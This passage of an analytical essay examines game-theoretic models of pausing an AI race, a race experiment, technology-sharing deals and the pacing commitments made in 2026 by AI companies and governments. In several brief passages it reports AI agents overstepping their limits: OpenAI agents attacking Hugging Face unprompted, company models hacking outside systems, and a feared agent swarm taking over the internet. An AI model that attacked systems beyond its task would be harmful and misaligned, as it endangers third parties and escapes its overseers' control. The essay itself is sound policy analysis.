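Below 0.31, the leader gains enough from a mutual pause that it does not want to break it, so the trailing bloc's inability to retaliate matters less. The obstacle is the trailing bloc's own temptation to break the pause. But the leader prefers the pause by only a small margin (0.2 in the example), and if it changed its mind, the trailing bloc could not hold it to the agreement.

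The leader could still police the trailing bloc, but to deter a bloc with a quarter of the control, it would need a 57 percent chance of discovering a breakout in time, compared with 32 percent between equals. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost and with a 12-month response window, this level of monitoring would cost each side 1.9, more than the 1.6 that the trailing bloc gets from the pause.

Agreements become harder to sustain well before a bloc is this weak. Between equals, Gan's monitored pause could last until month 18.9. If the follower expects 45 percent of the control instead of half, that limit falls to month 10.8, and at 40 percent it falls to month 2.9. By his formulas, no agreement could start if the follower expected less than about 38 percent. A country with a small share gains less from cooperating, so it is more tempted to break out and less willing to pay for inspections.

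All this depends heavily on the assumption that a successful breakout wins all the control, even for a bloc that would win only a quarter of it in an open race. This assumption is hard to believe for a trailing bloc with fewer chips, and the follower in Gan's simulation still finishes second after breaking out. If a breakout would win the trailing bloc less than half of the control, both it and the leader would keep the pause. A very weak bloc may therefore be a safe partner if its weakness also limits what it could gain by cheating.

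### Pausing from behind

Some people go further and think that a trailing bloc should stop first, publicly, in the hope that the leader will slow down as well. Their argument assumes that the trailing bloc expects to lose whatever it does. If it keeps racing, it pushes the leader to hurry, which makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI. If it stops and can prove it, it still loses, but the leader has time to be careful. The leader also has a reason to slow down, since it will win either way and would rather win safely.

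A rough calculation shows how low the laggard's chance of winning must be for stopping to be rational. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent if the laggard chases the leader and 20 percent if it stops and the leader slows down. Suppose also that winning adds as much value as surviving, and leave aside the money saved by stopping. The laggard should then stop if its chance of winning is below 14 percent. If it thinks the leader is only 50 percent likely to slow down, the limit falls to 7 percent. If winning adds four times as much value as surviving, as in Gan's example, the limit is below 4 percent even when the leader is certain to slow down.

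Few governments would admit to odds like that, and China's, with models four to eight months behind, has no obvious reason to. The argument also needs several other things to be true:

- The laggard must prefer the leader's victory to a catastrophe. Leaders who regard defeat as no better than extinction have no reason to make the leader safer.
- Second place must be worth little. If a bloc with second-rate AI could still defend itself and grow rich, stopping would cost it far more than a small chance of winning.
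- The leader must be able to confirm that the laggard has stopped and to resume in time if it starts again, which brings back the problems of inspection.
- A slower leader must actually be safer. A few months may achieve little if the alignment problem is very hard, and a sudden jump in capability could leave no time for a careful final stage.

Rivalry inside the leading bloc may be the biggest obstacle to mutual restraint. If every Chinese developer stopped, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete with each other. A Chinese pause would remove one of the best arguments against regulating them, but it wouldn't slow them down by itself.

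The models also differ on whether the follower's restraint helps at all. In Gan's game, a second racer doubles the risk, so the world becomes safer as soon as the follower stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger depends only on the most advanced system, and the follower does better to race until it catches up with a waiting leader. A trailing bloc therefore has more reason to pause if its own systems are dangerous than if they only put pressure on the leader.

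Nobody should try to get a trailing bloc to hold back by making its position hopeless. A leader could do this by racing even harder, but that would bring on the danger that the pause was supposed to reduce.

### What people did when they fell behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) suggests that people who fall behind take more risks, though its evidence is weaker than its title implies. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han analysed the choices of 338 participants, recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a technology race and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round.

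A Safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback grew with the proportion of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

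| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

Two players who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 27 points when the maximum risk was 60 percent and about 7 when it was 90 percent, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups, but the difference was small to moderate (about a third of a standard deviation).

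The clearest of the other patterns was imitation. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Position in the race had a smaller effect. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent.

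The result about falling behind is fragile. It is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis omits players' first-round choices. It also applies mainly after two Safe choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. In the simpler analyses, which don't separate these cases, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

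The experiment also leaves out the main reason for a trailing bloc to hold back, which is to reduce its own risk. Only a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose faced no danger from its own recklessness or anyone else's, and could not make itself safer by giving up. A trailing AI bloc, however, would also suffer in a catastrophe caused by either side.

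The rules also heavily rewarded a single Unsafe choice, which would win a nine-round game against someone who always chose Safe. Even in the riskiest group, that choice would carry only a 10 percent chance of a setback and would raise the player's expected score from 59 points to about 99. In Fernández Domingos and Han's theoretical analysis, starting with Unsafe is the equilibrium strategy at maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the other player, but participants in that group still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

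The finding about imitation is more useful for AI policy. It suggests that a trailing bloc is more likely to hold back if it sees the leader doing so, and that one visible breach could undo a lot of restraint.

### Technology in return for restraint

If holding back isn't in a trailing bloc's interest, the leader could offer it an incentive. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard gives up the race. The idea comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides some of that help and checks that those countries keep their commitment.

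In the model, two states can do research in each period. Research costs money and sometimes produces a discovery, which is useful in itself and might turn out to be transformative AI. The first state to develop transformative AI gains a lasting advantage, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research also sometimes causes an accident that harms both.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them never changes. If the laggard does any research, or the leader stops sharing, both go back to acting without a deal. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard steadily receives tested technology without doing the research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

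The size of the gap can decide whether both sides accept the deal. If the gap is too small, the laggard has a good chance of winning and won't give it up. If it is too large, the leader isn't worried about being overtaken and sees no reason to share. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the laggard refuses when it is one discovery behind, both accept when it is two behind, and the leader refuses when it is three or more behind.

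Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. In the example, the harm from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning it. If that harm falls to the same level as the benefit, the leader refuses to share technology, however large its lead, because it has less to fear from a race. The laggard's agreement is easier to get, since a laggard that is far enough behind would always rather receive technology than pay for its own research.

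The "neither too small nor too large" result doesn't always hold. If ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, a laggard far enough behind gives up without any deal. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader may keep sharing even with a laggard that is far behind, to stop it from experimenting. And if ordinary advances are valuable enough, both sides race however large or small the gap. The last case looks uncomfortably close to the present, when companies and governments want better AI for everyday commercial reasons.

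#### Why money may not work

If the leader offers to pay the laggard to stay out of the race, the laggard has reason to distrust the offer. While the payments continue, the leader keeps advancing and the laggard stands still. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to usefully rejoin, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will rejoin before that point, and a leader that foresees the laggard's return will stop paying even earlier. Each side then has reason to quit earlier still, so the deal fails. A single large payment at the start doesn't help, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

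Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the trailing bloc close enough to race if the leader cheats. This gives the trailing bloc the credible threat that a very weak bloc in Gan's game lacks. However, Stafford and Trager find some cases in which only money works. Sharing technology works better than money when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far away.

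#### If the parties can hide their research

Stafford and Trager also examine the deal when one side can't monitor the other. If the laggard can do research in secret, it can cheat while still receiving technology. For some parameter values the laggard gains by doing this, so the leader won't agree to share. But the deal can survive if transformative AI is a long way off, or if accidents are so likely or harmful that secret research isn't worth the risk. An accident would also reveal that the laggard had cheated.

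If the leader can hide its discoveries, the laggard can't insist on one old discovery for each new one. The leader could instead share on a fixed schedule. This arrangement always has some chance of collapsing by accident, because an unlucky leader may have nothing left to share when the date arrives, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

#### The nuclear precedent

The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the theory some support. The American and Soviet draft would only have stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without them objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots, and several were close enough to a bomb that the superpowers had to take the objection seriously. In 1958, US intelligence had estimated that some of these countries could build one within a decade. The final text of 1968 promised countries without nuclear weapons the fullest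 possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although Stafford and Trager cite an estimate that about 40 could build them.

Historians disagree about how much the technology mattered. Stafford and Trager discuss one who denies that the treaty was a bargain of this kind, on the grounds that the United States wasn't committed to helping signatories and did help some countries that hadn't signed. Other research has linked civilian nuclear assistance to a higher chance that a country will seek a bomb. Security guarantees from the superpowers also gave many countries less reason to want one.

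AI is a harder case because its peaceful and dangerous uses are difficult to separate. A general-purpose model that gets better at ordinary work may also get better at AI research or hacking, whereas a more efficient power station doesn't become a bomb. The laggard's progress would also shorten the time the laggard needed to reach a dangerous level if it broke the deal. A leader might prefer to let the laggard use the leader's models over the internet without revealing how they work. Stafford and Trager mention this option, but it has some of the same weakness as cash because the leader could cut off access at any moment.

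A trailing bloc may also be able to demand concessions without being a serious competitor in the race. Scher and Thiergart imagine a future in which the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work. China can't catch up, so it threatens war unless American development slows down. They reach a mostly one-sided agreement in which China inspects the United States and might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. China can enforce the agreement because its leverage comes from its army, not its ability to win the race. However, carrying out a threat of war is much more dangerous than carrying out a threat to resume research.

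The leader may also doubt that it needs to offer anything, since Chinese developers would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. *America First*, an essay that raises this possibility but calls it speculation, asks for measurements of how much each foreign model derives from American ones. If the share is high, the United States could obtain considerable Chinese restraint without offering anything in return, but only until Chinese developers learned to advance by themselves.

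### Would China accept second place?

Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing deal keeps the laggard the same distance behind until the leader wins. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. If they are right, China would reject this kind of technology sharing even if the gap were the right size.

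The evidence on what China would accept is thin, but it points the same way. *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have publicly opposed "new historical injustices" in AI. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. One anonymous remark can't establish a government's policy, but it does express a reasonable fear that if a weaker power agrees to stop competing, its weakness may become permanent.

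Salib and Goldstein conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. Trade is an obvious source of this pressure because Chinese developers depend on foreign chips and many Chinese companies sell to American customers.

Gan's numbers give a rough idea of how much pressure a deal would need. If the blocs are to share control equally, a penalty slightly above 0.7 is enough to stop either from breaking the pause, if the penalty is certain. If the trailing bloc is to get only a quarter of the control, the penalty must exceed 1.6. An agreement that leaves China far behind would therefore need more than twice the pressure of an equal one, which supports Salib and Goldstein's view that a deal has to offer China more than second place.

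The penalty also has to come early, because losing access to American markets would mean little to a country that had already won decisive control. The United States would have to discover a breakout and restrict trade while the breakout was still under way. China could retaliate against American companies, and each government would have to judge how long the other could bear the cost.

Restricting China's access to chips could make a later agreement harder. If the restrictions reduced the share of control China could expect, it would have less to gain from a mutual pause. In Gan's model, a fall in the follower's share from 50 to 40 percent shortens a monitored pause from almost 19 months to three. Throttling therefore works better as a threat the United States never has to carry out, or as an existing restriction it offers to lift. For the reasons given earlier, market access would be safer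 to offer than chips.

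## What have developers and governments done since a slowdown was proposed in 2026?

The heads of the leading American AI companies now say that frontier AI development should slow down, but most of what they and the US government have promised doesn't limit its speed. The firmest limits so far are short-term ones that Anthropic has placed on itself.

Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown in June 2026, in a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm. According to Quartz (2026), they asked for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier development together. They argued that AI was already speeding up AI research and might soon be able to design its own successors.

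### The September essay and its replies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive turned this into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, unprompted. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

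The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which is meant to let outsiders check any later limits and doesn't itself limit speed. Amodei also said that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

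The plan depends on its third step more than it may seem to. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models become critically capable, could greatly reduce the danger. But he also says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. That lead is four to eight months. Even if a rival would need about a year to catch up after the leading developers stopped, as the AI Futures Project estimates, American restraint alone would barely provide the one-year minimum Amodei wants. The rest of the time would have to come from an agreement with China, or from measures that slow China down, such as the export controls he supports.

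*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals replied within nine hours. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. All three endorsed the idea without specifying a speed or date. Altman also said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That might spare the company some shareholder pressure, but it doesn't slow OpenAI's research.

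Employees had also been putting more pressure on the companies. A few days before the essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies have signed the open letter in favour of pacing. Employees can't commit their companies to a slowdown, but they can make it harder for them to hire people or keep a breach quiet.

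President Trump was unimpressed by the proposal and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, The Times of Israel reports. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He also challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Berkowitz adds that nobody in China was changing their mind in a similar way.

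### An accord without penalties

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document sets out four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent supervision by the company's board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

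The Accord doesn't call for a slowdown, and it refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". In Gan's model, audits of this kind don't slow the race between labs. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

Outside evaluators are probably the most useful of the four layers, because internal controls had already failed at one signatory. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An evaluator who could publish such warnings would be harder to ignore than an employee who could only report them to managers, but an audit whose findings stayed inside the company would change much less.

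The governments of the United States and China took a smaller step in the same month. During President Xi's state visit, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could prevent a race that neither side intended. If a Chinese company's agents attacked American systems by accident, Beijing could say so before Washington treated the attack as deliberate. This makes a hotline well suited to what Putnam calls involuntary defection. But it can't reveal a breakout, since a cheating government wouldn't report itself, and a government could also use it to pass off a deliberate breach as an accident.

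### Did anyone slow down?

Model releases are the easiest thing to count, but they are a poor measure of how fast a company is developing AI. A company could release less while its researchers made rapid progress with models that only they could use. It could also release more often by dividing the same progress into smaller versions. Releases also lag behind development, so a model that goes on sale in October may have finished training months earlier, before anyone had promised anything. On the day of the Accord, OpenAI announced a range of products, including a personal assistant, that were meant to make AI more independent and capable. OpenAI had presumably been developing them since well before September, so the announcement is less at odds with Altman's endorsement of pacing than it looks.

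In November, the evaluation group METR published a study of Anthropic. From mid-August to late October, its researchers examined performance data for released and unreleased models, reviewed records of computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote the finding that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

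The doubling is a rough estimate. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. Progress on messier work may have been slower, since most of the evidence comes from tasks that a computer can grade. METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would end the acceleration within the next year.

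Amodei published his essay about halfway through the study, so the comparison with the previous year can't show whether Anthropic kept its word in the remaining six weeks. The study does show how much pacing would have to achieve, since a company that doubles its speed and then slows down by a quarter is still moving 50 percent faster than before.

The study also shows how much outside checking has advanced. METR told reporters that it had unprecedented access to internal data, and it publicly concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much development was accelerating. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information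 could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, and the same conflict between openness and secrecy makes inspections between blocs so difficult, though here it arose between an American company and evaluators it had invited.

Safety spending is even harder to judge. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks, but readers can't tell from this whether the fraction has grown. A yearly figure for the computing power used for safety research would be more useful, especially if evaluators could check what the company counted as safety.

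### Anthropic's waiting period

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. He also announced two limits that Anthropic would observe without waiting for a law.

The first is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company calls this an experiment and that the wait could grow over time. For the law, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. The AI Futures Project's version of the rule would make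 companies wait nine months.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost laughably small. If six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, and no progress happens during each wait, the pledge would delay that AI by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Under the same assumptions, the proposed law would delay it by 12 to 18 months, which is close to the year or two that Amodei says would make a real difference.

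Both figures are too generous, as Häggström says of his own, because research continues during the wait. METR's estimates give an idea of the loss. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, it would still move at 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. Over fourteen days, it would lose the equivalent of 5.6 days of progress at its current speed. The actual loss is probably smaller, since the company can keep using its previous model.

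| Length of wait | Delay over six generations if research stops | Delay if only the recent help from AI stops |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 34 days |
| 60 days | 12 months | 5 months |
| 90 days | 18 months | 7 months |

So even the proposed law might fall short of what Amodei wants, unless AI comes to do most of the research. A waiting period is more useful for slowing a future explosion in AI progress than for slowing development today.

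Anthropic's other limit sets it back sooner. The company put off pretraining its next model for six weeks or more, chiefly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. He called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

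Six weeks is a lot compared with a lead of a few months, and it is between a sixth and a third of the American lead over China. It is modest compared with the acceleration that METR found. Suppose the delay stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks of the year, which it surely didn't, since a company can keep improving the models it already has. At twice its old speed, Anthropic would still advance 77 percent more in the year than it used to. At 1.4 times, the lower estimate, it would advance 24 percent more. The delay would cancel out the acceleration only at 1.1 times, the bottom of METR's range.

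None of this could have shown up in METR's study, because its data end in October. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, so any gap in its releases would appear only well into 2027.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Both of these limits are unconditional, at least on paper. Under its older safety policy, Anthropic has promised to delay models that could cause a catastrophe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Earlier versions of the policy also warned that Anthropic might drop commitments that other developers didn't share.

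OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also had escape clauses. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change and remained more careful than the rival. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said that the company's adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them too.

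Conditional promises can be strong, depending on the condition. The grim trigger, for example, is conditional, and it works because each side knows what will end the other's restraint. OpenAI's clause depends on how a rival behaves, so a rival can avoid triggering it by being careful. Anthropic's clause depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, so a rival that caught up would release Anthropic from its promise even if the rival took every precaution.

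This is almost the reverse of the best outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader waits for the follower to catch up and then both pace their development. Anthropic's clause allows restraint to end when the follower catches up. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, it also isn't clear how often any of them has a significant lead.

| Promise | Does it limit speed? | Does it depend on rivals? | Who could check it? | What would a violator lose? |
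|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | No | The evaluators | Reputation |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slightly | No | The evaluators | Reputation |
| Anthropic's pledge to hold back dangerous models | Yes, if it judges a model dangerous | Yes, it lapses without a significant lead | Mainly Anthropic | Reputation |
| Endorsements by Musk, Altman and Hassabis | No | They don't say | Nobody, as they set no target | Very little |
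| White House Accord | No | No | Outside evaluators and company boards | Reputation and the president's goodwill |
| Hotline between the US and China | No | Each side relies on the other's reports | Intelligence agencies | The other side's trust |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Yes | No, it would bind all frontier developers | A government agency | Whatever the law laid down |

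A company's reputation matters somewhat to customers and recruits. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, it might also face lawsuits if it misdescribed its safety work. But these risks would do little to deter a company that expected to win the prize by breaking its word. Only the measure in the last row could allow a penalty as large as the earlier models require, and that measure isn't law.

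### First steps, or protection for the leaders?

Supporters of these promises can argue that it makes sense to admit evaluators first and limit the speed of development later. A speed limit does little if nobody can check compliance, and a company can admit evaluators without its competitors' agreement. Once evaluators work inside every frontier lab, a common rule becomes much easier to enforce.

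Amodei also thinks restraint could spread through what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This turns part of safety from a public good into a private one, because a careful company gets better staff. A race to the top seems a plausible way to spread embedded evaluators. It is less likely to spread delay, since ambitious researchers and paying customers tend to like the newest model.

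Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set this example, which draws others into racing too. Amodei admits the tension and concedes that a company can lead the race to the top from second place, though less powerfully. This weakens his reason for staying first. Häggström goes further and thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its rivals do. If Gan's model of three labs is right, stopping would remove some of the danger but leave most of it.

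Other critics doubt the motive. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". This is less convincing for a waiting period that applies only to frontier models, since that holds back the leaders and helps everyone behind them catch up. It is more convincing for audits and resident evaluators, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. It is also more convincing for permission for the leading companies to discuss their pace with each other, and antitrust lawyers are wary of that permission for this reason.

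Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability. These positions also count against the idea that he only wants protection, because a company seeking comfortable rules would normally want a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits.

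The charge that the promises require little sacrifice has better support. The Accord has no penalties, and the waiting period sets progress back by less than a week per model. Investors didn't seem alarmed either. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh, though one morning's trading is weak evidence and investors may have liked the prospect of better security. The main exception is the six-week delay, which has lost Anthropic six weeks of revenue if the new model would have earned money from its first day on sale.

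These readings lead to different expectations:

- If the promises are first steps, Anthropic's wait should grow towards the 60 to 90 days it wants in law, other companies should adopt waits of their own, and evaluators should keep publishing findings that embarrass their hosts.
- If they protect incumbents, the companies should push hard for audits and for an exemption from antitrust law, and lose interest when a bill would limit their own speed.
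- If they are cheap gestures, the waits should stay short and the redactions extensive, and the companies' interest should fade along with the threat of legislation.

That threat makes the record so far hard to interpret. Berkowitz suggested in September that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Lotz reports that by the end of November, power was about to shift in Washington and calls for new restrictions were growing. Both sincere and cynical companies would make promises in those circumstances. It would be easier to tell them apart if a rival released a clearly better model while Anthropic was still waiting to train its own.
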